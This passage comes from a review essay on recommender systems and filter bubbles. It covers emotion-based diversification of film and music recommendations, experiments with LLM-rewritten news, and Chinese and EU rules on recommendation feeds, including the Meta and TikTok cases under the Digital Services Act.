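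He and Fan (2025) give emotion a larger role in *Emotion as a Cross-Layer Mechanism in Filter Bubbles*. They argue that feelings such as anger and threat influence what people look for, tie them more closely to their own group and shape what algorithms recommend, and that these effects strengthen one another. Their article is a review with no new data. The YouTube audit covers only the effect on recommendations, because its accounts had no feelings and belonged to no group. To test the full argument, researchers would have to change the emotional tone of real people's feeds, then track what they chose, whom they followed and what the system recommended next.

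## Films chosen for emotional variety

A recommender can also use emotion scores like EmoRec's to vary a list, so that it includes a funny film, a frightening one and a sad one. *Using Emotion Diversification Based on Movie Reviews to Improve the User Experience* (Lansman, Mokryn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 115 people. Emotionally varied lists seemed to cover people's tastes better than other lists, and people were more satisfied with the system. But the experiment measured reactions to recommendations in one session, not what anyone watched later, and a list can mix emotions without mixing subjects or opinions. Three related systems use emotion in other ways, and researchers have tried only one, a map of musical moods, on people.

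### How reviews become emotion scores

The experiment used MovieLens 10M, a public set of about ten million film ratings. As Lansman (2025) explains in a doctoral thesis with the same title, the team used reviews from IMDb, an online film database, to score each film on Plutchik's eight emotions. The team called these scores the film's "emotional signature".

A film's signature is essentially a count of the emotion words in its reviews. In *Intended Movie Experience*, Golubovikj, Mokryn and Tkalčič pooled all the reviews of a film, dropped common words such as "the", and cut the rest down to their stems, so that "frightened" and "frightening" counted as the same word. They then looked up each word in the NRC lexicon, a dictionary that links words to emotions, counted the matches for each emotion and normalised the counts.

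The signature is meant to capture the emotion a film induces in its viewers, not the emotion expressed in its script. Earlier work by Mokryn's team supports this reading. Signatures correlated with hand-collected measurements of the emotions that films evoked, and they could be used to predict a film's genre. The signatures of sequels were also more similar to each other than to those of random films or other films in the genre.

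Counting words still produces errors. For example, a reviewer who was "afraid the jokes would fall flat" raises a comedy's fear score. Films' signatures can also be very close together. Two films that Golubovikj and colleagues use as examples score 0.13 and 0.12 for fear and 0.09 and 0.11 for joy, and differ by at most 0.05 on any emotion. Small quirks in how people write reviews could therefore change which films count as far apart.

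Signatures also describe films better than they describe viewers. Golubovikj and colleagues compared them with viewers' ratings of how pleasurable and how meaningful each film was. *The Hangover* is an example of a pleasurable film, and *Manchester by the Sea* of a meaningful one. The signatures accounted for about 20% of the variation in pleasure and 11% of the variation in meaning. But the signatures of the films a person liked barely predicted whether that person generally looked for pleasure or for meaning.

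Variety has an advantage over matching, because emotion matching requires a good guess about which emotions a person wants. Earlier research cited by the same team found that many people want pleasure at some times and meaning at others. Diversification needs scores only for the films, and viewers decide what they feel like watching.

### Re-ranking four films by hand

Emotion diversification is a form of re-ranking, which means reordering a list of already relevant items to meet a further aim. A common general procedure has four steps:

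1. Predict how much the person will like each film, and keep the best candidates.
2. Put the candidate with the highest prediction at the top of the list.
3. Give each remaining candidate a new score: (1 − w) × relevance + w × average emotional distance from the films already on the list.
4. Add the film with the highest score, then repeat step 3 until the list is full.

The weight w runs from 0 (relevance only) to 1 (variety only). Suppose Mara wants to watch a film and the service can show her three of these four invented candidates. For simplicity, each film has three emotion scores instead of eight, and the scores are further apart than real ones often are.

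| Film | Relevance | Joy | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding comedy | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Road-trip comedy | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| War drama | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ghost story | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The distance between two films is half the sum of the differences between their scores. The wedding comedy and the war drama differ by 0.6 on joy, 0.2 on fear and 0.4 on sadness, so their distance is 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6. The two comedies are 0.1 apart. The ghost story is 0.7 from each comedy and 0.5 from the war drama.

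With w at 0.3, the wedding comedy goes first because it has the highest relevance. The scores for second place are:

- road-trip comedy: 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.625
- war drama: 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.67
- ghost story: 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63

The war drama gets the place. For third place, the system averages each remaining film's distance from the two films already chosen. The average is 0.3 for the road-trip comedy and 0.6 for the ghost story, which gives them scores of 0.685 and 0.60, so the road-trip comedy completes the list. Other weights produce other lists:

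| Place | w = 0 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wedding comedy | Wedding comedy | Wedding comedy |
| Second | Road-trip comedy | War drama | Ghost story |
| Third | War drama | Road-trip comedy | War drama |

Raising w from 0 to 0.3 changes only the order of the films. Above about 0.45, the ghost story replaces the road-trip comedy. This raises intra-list diversity, measured with these emotional distances, from 0.40 to 0.60, and lowers the average relevance of the three films from 0.82 to 0.73. How much that loss matters depends on how accurate the relevance scores are.

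### Variety without emotions

Recommenders can also vary a list by using latent factors, which are patterns of taste found in people's ratings. A method called matrix factorisation uses the ratings to give each film a short list of numbers, one for each factor, that predict who will like it. Some factors seem to correspond to recognisable qualities, such as serious or escapist, but the software does not label them. A system can therefore choose films that differ on these factors without anyone being able to say how the films differ.

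In *Using latent features diversification to reduce choice difficulty in recommendation lists*, Willemsen, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2011) used the factors to tackle choice overload, the unpleasant difficulty of choosing from many good options. Their program took a group of each person's highest-ranked films, picked the one nearest the centre of the group, and then kept adding the film farthest from those already picked. It did not weigh relevance again at this stage. The team kept the group small enough that its best and worst predicted ratings differed by not much more than the model's usual error, so swapping one film for another made little difference to relevance.

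In their user study, participants found more diverse lists more varied, more attractive and easier to choose from. Variety could have made choosing harder, because someone who picks a comedy from a mixed list gives up a ghost story as well as another comedy. Researchers call this "trade-off difficulty", and one theory predicts that people struggle to choose from both very uniform and very varied lists.

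Choice overload does not always occur either. Willemsen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average effect of zero, because long lists put people off in some studies and helped them in others. They argue that recommendations are especially likely to cause it, because every film on the list is appealing and none stands out.

### What the 115 participants reported

Knijnenburg also worked on the 2025 experiment, which compared three versions of a purpose-built film recommender. One used emotion diversification, one used an existing method based on latent factors, and one did not diversify its list. The team showed the films either as a list or as a graph, and expected the graph to make the reasons for the recommendations clearer.

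Emotion diversification did significantly better than both alternatives on satisfaction with the system and on perceived taste coverage, which is how well the recommendations seemed to cover the range of things a person likes. People did not rate its recommendations as significantly worse, or the trade-offs between films as significantly harder.

The findings on quality and difficulty are weaker than those on coverage and satisfaction. If each person used only one version, about 38 people used each. A study of that size would usually detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate drop in quality. The effects it did find may also be smaller in reality, because only large estimates reach statistical significance in a small study.

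Emotional variety may have beaten latent variety because people can see it. Viewers can tell a wedding comedy from a ghost story, but two films that are far apart on latent factors may look much the same to them. Alternatively, reviews may contain information about films that ratings lack. The experiment compared complete methods, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing a version that tells people the emotional mix of each list with one that hides it would help to separate them.

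Lansman and colleagues did not measure the range of subjects or political opinions, so we can learn little about filter bubbles from their results. Better taste coverage means that a list matches more of what a person already likes, and the system drew its candidates from films it predicted that person would enjoy. If Mara's video app used emotion diversification, it could show her a funny baking disaster, a sad film about a restaurant closing and a tense cooking contest, and her feed would still be almost entirely about cooking. Three documentaries could inspire, anger and frighten her while all supporting the same political party.

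Satisfaction in one session does not show that people will watch a wider range of films. Sun and colleagues tried broader lists on MovieLens and found no significant change in the variety of films people rated, though those lists mixed kinds of film, not emotions. Testing whether emotional variety works differently would require giving people emotionally varied lists for several months, retraining the recommender on their choices and recording what they watched.

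### A map of musical moods

In an emotionally diversified list, the system sets how far apart the items are, whereas the music recommender MoodPlay lets listeners choose by moving around a map. *Moodplay* (Andjelkovic, Parra and O'Donovan, 2018) places musical artists and 266 moods on the same map, with similar moods close together. The moods form three main groups: vital, sublime (which includes tender and peaceful moods) and uneasy.

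The groups come from the Geneva Emotional Music Scales, a model of the emotions that music evokes. Many earlier music maps used only pleasantness and excitement, so fear and anger ended up in almost the same place.

A listener begins by naming some favourite artists. MoodPlay puts a marker on the map according to the moods of those artists and recommends others with similar moods and a similar sound. A slider changes how much mood counts and how far from the marker recommendations can come. MoodPlay therefore starts by matching moods, but the listener can see other moods on the map and move towards them.

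The researchers tested four versions with 279 people:

- a ranked list of artists, with no map
- the same kind of list, with the recommended artists highlighted on a map
- a map on which listeners could move to get new recommendations
- a map whose recommendations also depended on the trail of the listener's moves

People rated the system as very novel and fun to use. Seeing the moods on a map significantly improved their understanding of the recommendations, and they tended to trust the versions with a map more once the researchers accounted for how trusting each person was in general. The trail was too confusing.

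Andjelkovic and colleagues studied user experience and recommendation accuracy, so their results can't show whether the map broadened anyone's taste. A map might help people who don't know what to ask for, like some of Xie and Qi's participants. A listener who never hears peaceful music can see where it is on MoodPlay's map. But the listener still has to go there, and MovieLens users rarely used their diversity slider.

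### Emotional fit as part of serendipity

Benayad and Zellou (2026), in *Emotion-Aware Serendipity Recommendation from Textual Reviews*, use emotion to look for pleasant surprises among Amazon products. Their system re-ranks products by relevance, novelty, unexpectedness and emotional compatibility, which is how well a product's emotional profile fits the shopper's. The profiles come from reviews and cover surprise, curiosity, trust, nostalgia, frustration and enchantment.

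Emotional compatibility is a form of matching, so this system does nearly the opposite of what Lansman and colleagues did. Its novelty and unexpectedness scores favour products unlike those the shopper knows, while its emotional score favours familiar feelings. Matching emotions could make an unfamiliar product more welcome, but it could also narrow the emotional range of the list, as it did in most of the EmoRec tests.

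Any system of this kind must treat frustration separately. Someone who has written several angry reviews of broken kettles has a history full of frustration but does not want more products that frustrate people.

To build the profiles, Benayad and Zellou wrote a list of words and phrases for each emotion and labelled a review with that emotion if it contained at least one item from the list. They then trained six BERT classifiers on these labels, hoping the classifiers would also learn to use context. They acknowledge that the labels are rough and that no one checked them against human judgements of every review. A second version of the system tracks combinations of emotions, such as nostalgia and trust in the same review, and groups similar combinations.

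The test used 10,000 reviews of 4,899 products by 1,582 people. Relevance and unexpectedness alone were not enough, and adding emotional compatibility improved the recommendations. But the test was offline, so no shopper saw the recommendations or reported being surprised by them. The measures of success included novelty and unexpectedness, which the system already used to rank products, so high scores on those two partly reflect its design. Products also averaged only about two reviews each, so one nostalgic customer could give a product a nostalgic profile.

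### A score for emotion, topic and politics

Emotional variety leaves out subjects and political views, and Bojic, in *A Novel Model for Diversifying AI-Based Recommender Systems for Societal Well-Being*, proposes covering all three in a single score:

S = w₁ × E + w₂ × C + w₃ × P

Here E is the similarity between an item's emotional profile and the user's, C is the similarity of their topics, and P is a political term. The three weights add up to 1, and the service or the user can change them. For politics, each item and each user has a position between 0 and 1, with opposite ends of the political spectrum at the two extremes:

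P = 1 − |user's position − item's position|

Bojic intends this term to favour items with a different political leaning from the user's, but the printed formula favours items with a similar one. For a user at 0.2, an item at 0.2 gets a P of 1, the highest possible value, and an item at 0.9 gets 0.3. Since E and C also rise with similarity, the whole score favours items that resemble what the user already likes.

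The reported results nevertheless show large gains in variety. Bojic tested the model on MovieLens data. The emotion scores came from film descriptions and reviews, and the political scores came from a database of political films and from IMDb users' tags. In the table below, precision is the share of recommended films that were relevant, and coverage is the share of the catalogue that the system recommended to at least one user.

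| Model | Precision | Intra-list diversity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Content-based filtering | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Re-ranking for variety | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Combined score | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The gains may come from the training, which penalised a lack of emotional, topical or political variety, rather than from the formula itself. Bojic writes that variety increased on all three dimensions, but a single figure for intra-list diversity can't show how much of the increase was political. The test had no viewers, so it didn't examine the claim that such a system would make people more open-minded and society less polarised.

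Reversing the political term would not be enough to produce a balanced list. If P were the distance between the two positions, a user at 0.2 would get the highest scores for items at 1, the far end of the opposing side, and the lowest for items at 0.2, so one narrow feed would replace another. The re-ranking procedure avoids this because it measures how far the items on a list are from one another rather than from the user. If it used political positions instead of emotion scores, it could put items from both sides and the centre on the same list, provided that step 1 had kept them as relevant.

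## News rewritten to match the reader's mood

Emotion-based recommenders usually choose among items that already exist. A language model can instead rewrite an article so that a hopeful reader gets a hopeful version and an angry reader an angry one. In *Hope, Fear, or Anger?*, Eknes-Riple, Jeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could interest people in the topics they like least. A matching tone made readers more likely to pick an article on such a topic as their favourite, but the topic still mattered more than the mood. The experiment covered one short session and did not measure political viewpoints, so it is weak evidence about filter bubbles. The method also raises an ethical problem, because it alters journalists' work and because fear and anger held readers' attention better than hope did.

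### How the experiment worked

The team built a news site from 150 *Washington Post* opinion articles, 50 each on politics, immigration, and climate and the environment. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote hopeful, fearful and angry versions of each article. The 150 participants, all Americans recruited online, first reported which of these three emotions they felt. They then browsed 21 unaltered articles and named their favourite and least favourite topics.

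A second page showed rewritten articles on only those two topics, side by side in two columns. The researchers randomly chose which column matched the reader's mood, and the other column used one of the two remaining tones. For example, a hopeful reader who likes climate news most and immigration news least might see either hopeful climate articles beside angry immigration articles, or angry climate articles beside hopeful immigration articles.

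After reading, each person picked one favourite article. The researchers treated a favourite from the least-liked topic as an indirect sign that the reader had become more open to that topic. Asking for one favourite forces people to choose between the columns even if they disliked every article, and it does not show how much they would read on either topic.

### What the odds ratios mean

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. The team compared every article with those that were on the least-liked topic and in a mismatched tone.

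| Article | Odds of being the favourite, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Least-liked topic, mismatched tone | 1 (baseline) |
| Least-liked topic, matching tone | 3.82 |
| Favourite topic, mismatched tone | 7.38 |
| Favourite topic, matching tone | 9.40 |

Eknes-Riple and colleagues describe the last figure as making a choice "over 9 times more likely", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If a baseline article had a 2% chance of becoming the favourite, an odds ratio of 3.82 would raise that chance to 7.2%, or 3.6 times the original. The same odds ratio would raise a 20% chance to 49%, less than two and a half times the original.

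Topic mattered more than mood. An article on a favourite topic in a mismatched tone had almost twice the odds of one on the least-liked topic in a matching tone. When the team examined the two separately, a matching tone multiplied the odds by 1.63 and a favourite topic by 3.80.

Having readers choose a single favourite also inflates the effect of tone, because the two columns compete for one choice. Suppose a favourite topic makes an article four times as appealing, a matching tone makes it twice as appealing, and readers' choices split in proportion to appeal. When the favourite topic has the matching tone, it beats the least-liked topic by 8 to 1, and 11% of readers choose the least-liked topic. When the least-liked topic has the matching tone instead, the ratio is 4 to 2 and 33% choose it, so its share triples although the tone only doubles its appeal.

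The published ratios imply a similar pattern. By a rough calculation, a matching tone raised the least-liked topic's share of favourites from about 10% to 34%, so about two-thirds of readers still chose their favourite topic. Judging by the p-value of .015, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 11.

Nobody saw unaltered articles on the second page, so matching may not have attracted readers at all. If hopeful readers were only avoiding a frightening article about immigration, the original might have done as well as the hopeful version. The researchers also did not break the results down by mood, so they could not show whether matching worked equally well for hopeful, fearful and angry readers.

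### Fear drew clicks and anger held attention

The team also compared the three tones regardless of the reader's mood. Fearful articles had 44% higher odds of a click than the other two combined, while hopeful articles had 26% lower odds. Angry articles showed no clear difference in clicks, but people spent about 12 seconds longer on them than on hopeful ones. Reading times for fearful articles fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

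Earlier experiments by members of the same group also found that negative rewriting had the stronger effects. In *Emotional Reframing of Economic News using a Large Language Model* (2024), 200 people read economic articles in either a neutral version by a human journalist or a version that GPT-4 had rewritten to be angry, fearful or hopeful. The angry and fearful versions produced stronger negative emotions than the neutral one, while the hopeful version had little effect. Trust in the articles hardly varied between versions.

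Jeng, Kasangu and colleagues (2024), in *Negativity Sells?*, asked 300 people whether they would pay for a news service like the one they had just tried. When headlines appeared with a negative image, willingness to pay averaged about 2.22 out of 5 for negative headlines and about 1.62 for positive ones. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so few people were keen to pay, but negative headlines made them less reluctant.

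### Whether a matching tone opens a filter bubble

Eknes-Riple and colleagues suggest that emotional matching could reduce selective exposure, but in their data tone predicted little about which articles people chose. Pseudo-R² measures how much better a model predicts choices than one that gives every article the same chance, with 0 meaning no better. It was 0.010 for tone alone, 0.060 for topic alone, and 0.077 for both together. Such figures are often low for individual choices, but a service that relied on tone would still be guessing most of the time.

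Participants may not have been avoiding their least-liked topic. They ranked only three topics, all prominent in politics, and someone can rank climate third and still follow it closely. The researchers also did not record which side each article took. A supporter of immigration who usually reads about climate might have picked a hopeful article praising immigration, and so moved to a new subject without meeting an opposing view.

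The researchers asked about mood once, at the start, although their group's earlier work suggests that angry and fearful articles can change it. Over many sessions, angry readers could become angrier and get even more of these angry articles, the kind of "emotion chamber" Sertkan and Neidhardt feared EmoRec could create.

*Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives* (Sun, Zent and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial, in which rewriting added little to the more direct method of balancing American and world news. For five weeks, 120 American readers received a daily email newsletter of Associated Press stories. One group got stories on the topics they usually read. For a second group, the system also balanced American and world news in the proportions the agency published. A third group got the same balance, but GPT-4o mini rewrote the headlines and summaries of some of the added stories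 to connect them with the reader's interests. For example, it turned a story about auroras on Jupiter into one about advances in space imaging for someone interested in technology.

Balancing the newsletter reduced the gap between the news mix that people clicked on and the mix on offer by about 93%. Rewriting made no significant further difference. Headlines that mentioned a related event the person had already read about raised the odds of a click by about 42%, but the system could write them for only 10% of the stories. Only 67 of the 120 people clicked on anything, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Sun and colleagues warn that one-off studies may overestimate what recommenders designed for variety can achieve. The trial tested relevance, not emotion, but this warning applies to both.

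Opposing views may be easier to accept when a language model makes the wording calmer instead of matching the reader's mood. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested this on opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. In the first experiment, a model replaced charged words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". This had no effect on the 176 conservatives tested. In the second, with 348 conservatives and liberals, the model could also reframe the whole headline. People became more open to considering the article's perspective, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, and liberals were not put off.

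This experiment measured people's willingness to consider a political view, which the mood study did not. The gain was small, at a fifth of a point. Conservative raters who compared the headlines side by side thought the rewriting had changed factual claims in 24% of cases after the word swaps and in 38% after the deeper reframing.

Feroz and Kunst also asked six language models to play the participants. All six predicted that the word swaps would work, although the swaps had not worked on real readers. A publisher that tested its rewriting only on simulated readers could therefore introduce a useless or harmful change.

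### The objection to manipulation

A Facebook experiment had provoked a similar objection a decade earlier. For one week in January 2012, the company left some emotional posts out of the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The researchers called this emotional contagion, meaning that emotions spread from person to person.

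The change was tiny, about one emotional word in every thousand, and a person's choice of words is only a rough guide to their feelings. The small effect did not quiet the critics, who objected mainly to the lack of consent. Facebook had relied on users' agreement to its general data policy. The journal that published the study later expressed concern that people might not have had a proper chance to give informed consent or opt out. Kramer apologised and wrote that the research benefits may not have justified all the anxiety.

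Eknes-Riple's participants, by contrast, had volunteered for a study. A news site that adopted the method would face the same question of consent as Facebook. It would also interfere more deeply. Facebook hid posts but did not alter the ones it showed, whereas emotional rewriting could turn a columnist's hopeful argument into a fearful one and publish it under the columnist's name.

If each reader gets a different version of a story, other people may not know what that person read. This is close to Pariser's original worry that people are alone in their filter bubbles and cannot see them. One defence of rewriting news this way is that editors have always chosen headlines for their emotional pull, but everyone sees an editor's headline, so the writer can complain about it and a rival can criticise it.

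A model can also change more than a story's tone. In *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), three political scientists checked rewritten versions of three news stories. The rewriting had removed an attacker's nationality from one story, which obscured the political argument that followed the attack. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that all the language models tested made essays more emotional when revising them.

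The objection is stronger if the publisher earns money from clicks. On the Norwegian team's site, fearful articles drew more clicks, angry articles kept people reading longer, and hopeful articles did neither. A publisher paid by the click would therefore lose money by giving hopeful articles to hopeful readers. It would earn more by showing everyone frightening articles, much as ranking by engagement can favour angry posts. Eknes-Riple and colleagues acknowledge that emotional rewriting could become sensationalism or manipulation.

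The same technique can be used for gentler purposes. *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026) describes using language models to restyle hateful and toxic comments, which often shifted their emotion from negative towards neutral or positive. *Using large language models to 'lighten the mood'*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes satirical rewriting for people who avoid the news. Each service would still have to decide which emotions its readers should feel, and readers who want serious news might resent the satire.

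### Disclosure and opting out

Eknes-Riple and colleagues reply that a service should tell readers when it changes the emotional tone of a story and let them opt out. They also asked people how they felt instead of inferring it, which protects privacy and avoids legal limits on some kinds of emotion recognition.

The best test of disclosure had discouraging results. Khatiwada and colleagues gave 180 people one of four rewritten versions of an article about American disaster relief, and another 45 people the original. Emotionally intense versions raised negative feelings, with disgust rising from 2.62 for the original to as much as 3.36 on a five-point scale, and anxiety from 2.84 to as much as 3.53. The researchers then told people that a language model had altered the text, showed them the original and asked them to rate the article again.

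Trust fell by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, while ratings of bias did not reliably change. The paper's abstract reports that disclosure modestly improved trust, which contradicts its results section. Nobody rated the article twice without a disclosure, so the second reading alone could have caused the drop. Even if the label did make people slightly warier, it does not help them work out what the model changed.

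An opt-out would protect readers who know they want one, but most people leave settings alone, so most would probably keep getting rewritten news if it were the default. MovieLens users seldom moved their diversity slider, and the news readers whom Moeller and colleagues studied made little use of their controls. Asking readers to opt in, with the original article one click away, would come closer to the consent that Facebook's users never had a chance to give.

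Neither step would help the columnist, and a publisher would need the columnist's permission separately. A site could avoid that problem by recommending an existing article in the tone the reader prefers, as EmoRec does. Readers would have less choice, because there may be no hopeful article on the subject that day, but every article would keep its author's words.

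## Rules in China and the European Union

China and the European Union both regulate recommenders so that users depend less on what each company chooses to offer. Chinese regulators have told platforms to make their recommendations more varied. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that works without profiling and to reduce the harm their recommenders may do, but it does not require varied recommendations. There is little public evidence that either approach has made feeds more varied.

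### China's recommendation rules

Chinese writers usually call the problem an "information cocoon", a phrase from *Infotopia* (2006) by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein was writing about party politics, but Chinese researchers apply the phrase to all kinds of information. Liu, Wan and Yu (2024) report that by November 2020 a Chinese database held 532 articles on information cocoons, while the international database Web of Science held two.

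China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. The aims listed in the official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), include promoting socialist core values and protecting national security and users' rights. According to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a service must tell users that it recommends content by algorithm and publish the basic principles behind the algorithm. It must offer either recommendations that ignore personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off, and it must let users delete the tags it has attached to them. It may not build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

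Article 12 of the Chinese rules only encourages services to remove duplicates and spread out similar items. Breaching it is not among the violations that can bring a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (very roughly €1,200 to €12,000), according to the penalty clause as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, but breaching the articles on the off switch and addictive models is. The fine is trivial for a large platform, but regulators can also suspend a service's updates, which would cost far more.

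Article 11 requires services to prominently display content that fits "mainstream" values on front pages and trending lists. A feed could therefore cover more subjects from the same political angle, which would count as an improvement if diversity were measured by the number of categories.

### The campaign against information cocoons

On 24 November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies announced a campaign against abuses of algorithms. It ran until 14 February 2025. TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) lists among the targets information cocoons created by similar recommendations, rigged trending topics, the treatment of delivery workers and price discrimination against loyal customers.

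The notice went further than the 2022 rules. It told platforms to set up safeguards against cocoons, vary their recommendations more, and stop pushing highly similar content to keep people hooked. It also barred them from forcing users to pick interest tags. Companies had to inspect themselves against a checklist, which Cai sets out for a Chinese law firm's clients in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. Its items on cocoons cover how users choose interests, how the company manages user tags, whether its measures against addiction work, and how it protects personal information. A company could do well on three of the four without changing the mix of anybody's feed. Cai also calls the cocoon a kind of picky eating and says users' own psychology contributes to it along with the algorithm, so part of the problem is selective exposure.

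In May 2025 the regulator announced the results. *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (Dou, 2025) reports that the platforms had started to overhaul their algorithms and that Douyin had introduced a "content preference evaluation" feature. These are new features and intentions, not a measured change in what people see. A platform could easily provide that evidence by publishing the spread of categories in users' feeds before and after the campaign.

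The closest independent evidence is *PersonaAct*, a small 2026 audit that found feeds on Bilibili still narrowed. It did not compare these feeds with those from earlier years, so the narrowing might have been worse without the campaign.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its articles matter most here:

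- Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, with the reasons for their relative importance. If users have a choice of ranking, the control must be directly and easily accessible.
- Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling.
- Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and mental well-being.
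- Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

If Mara's video app were large enough, it would have to tell her that it ranks clips largely by what she has finished watching, but not that cooking now fills 97% of her feed.

Very large platforms must also pay for yearly independent audits, but the auditors have not always looked closely. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes how YouTube's auditors said they had changed the options, inspected the results and found that the choice affected them. The audit reports for Facebook and Instagram are nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the two services work differently and have different users.

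### Bits of Freedom against Meta

A Dutch court, not the European Commission, issued the first ruling on what counts as a real choice of feed. Facebook and Instagram both had a feed without profiling, but it was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election.

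On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the court saw choosing the unprofiled feed as a deliberate act, so it did not accept that someone who merely opens another part of the app has chosen to undo it. The court also reasoned that making people repeat the choice causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. It ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice in place and make the control easy to reach, and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance.

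Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though about 4% of users got them later.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), decided on 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal left the orders in place and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, so Meta would reach the limit after 100 days instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The judges rejected its complaint that a small "v" symbol on Instagram was too obscure a way to reach the other feed, reasoning that people know such arrows open a menu. They did not consider its objection that the unprofiled version lacks useful functions, because Bits of Freedom had attached no claim to it.

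In that appeal, Meta withdrew its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, but said it would contest the finding in full proceedings. It has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. For now the orders protect only users in the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that the Commission has never issued guidance on how to comply with the rule on accessible choices. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, has complained that YouTube's unprofiled option is also hard to reach, and wants it on the landing page.

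The court's orders concern access to a choice of feed and do not change the profiled feed, which remains the default.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's profiled "For You" feed breaks the DSA. It is concerned about "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), deliberately chose ones that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules. The alleged harm comes from repetition. The Commission's concern is narrower than the worry about filter bubbles, because a feed made up almost entirely of cooking videos would be just as repetitive but probably would not count as a systemic risk.

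TikTok already tries to break up such sequences with "dispersion" models, which avoid recommending a run of similar videos. How much this helps depends on how much repetition the models still allow. If Mara's app only banned two cooking clips in a row, cooking could still take up half her feed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that TikTok's 2025 risk report does not state how much repetition the company tolerates. The report rates the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many rule-breaking videos TikTok removed. Those figures can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that break no rules.

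The Commission also found that the "Not Interested" button stops working after a while, but in the tests by Kaplan and colleagues, the button reduced a topic more than skipping its videos did. Both findings could be right, because a person, unlike a test account, may press the button and then watch the next such video to the end. According to the press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less. Outsiders cannot check this, because the Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them.

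The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what people say they want and to stop using viewing time as a signal. That would weaken the feedback loop at its source, but people's stated interests can be narrow too. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", as Euronews reported in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok can now reply, and the procedure has no deadline. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has already fined X €120 million under the DSA, but for breaching transparency duties.

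### Whether an unprofiled feed is more varied

Article 38 lets each platform decide what replaces profiling. Platforms usually show either the newest posts from accounts a person follows or whatever is popular, and neither option is designed for variety.

Most measurements come from X, and their results are mixed. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), 243 people used only the algorithmic timeline for one week and only the chronological one for another, in random order. The algorithmic timeline contained less news, but its news was less extreme and less often in line with the user's own politics. In the later experiment by Gauthier's team, Democrats also saw a slightly larger share of conservative posts with the algorithm on. Yet the chronological feeds in that study had a more even mix of news, activist and entertainment posts. By a rough calculation, they scored 0.96 for evenness,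 where 1 is an equal split, against 0.86 for the algorithmic feeds. Turning profiling off therefore seems to give a better mix of account types but a slightly worse mix of political views.

Popularity lists have a different drawback. On Spotify, people shown the most popular podcasts had more varied listening habits, on average, than people shown personalized suggestions, but their habits were also more alike.

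An unprofiled feed also ensures that people who follow a wide range of accounts see them. Fabbri leaves open whether many people will use such a feed, but readers and film fans in earlier experiments made little use of the controls they had.

### Emotion under EU law

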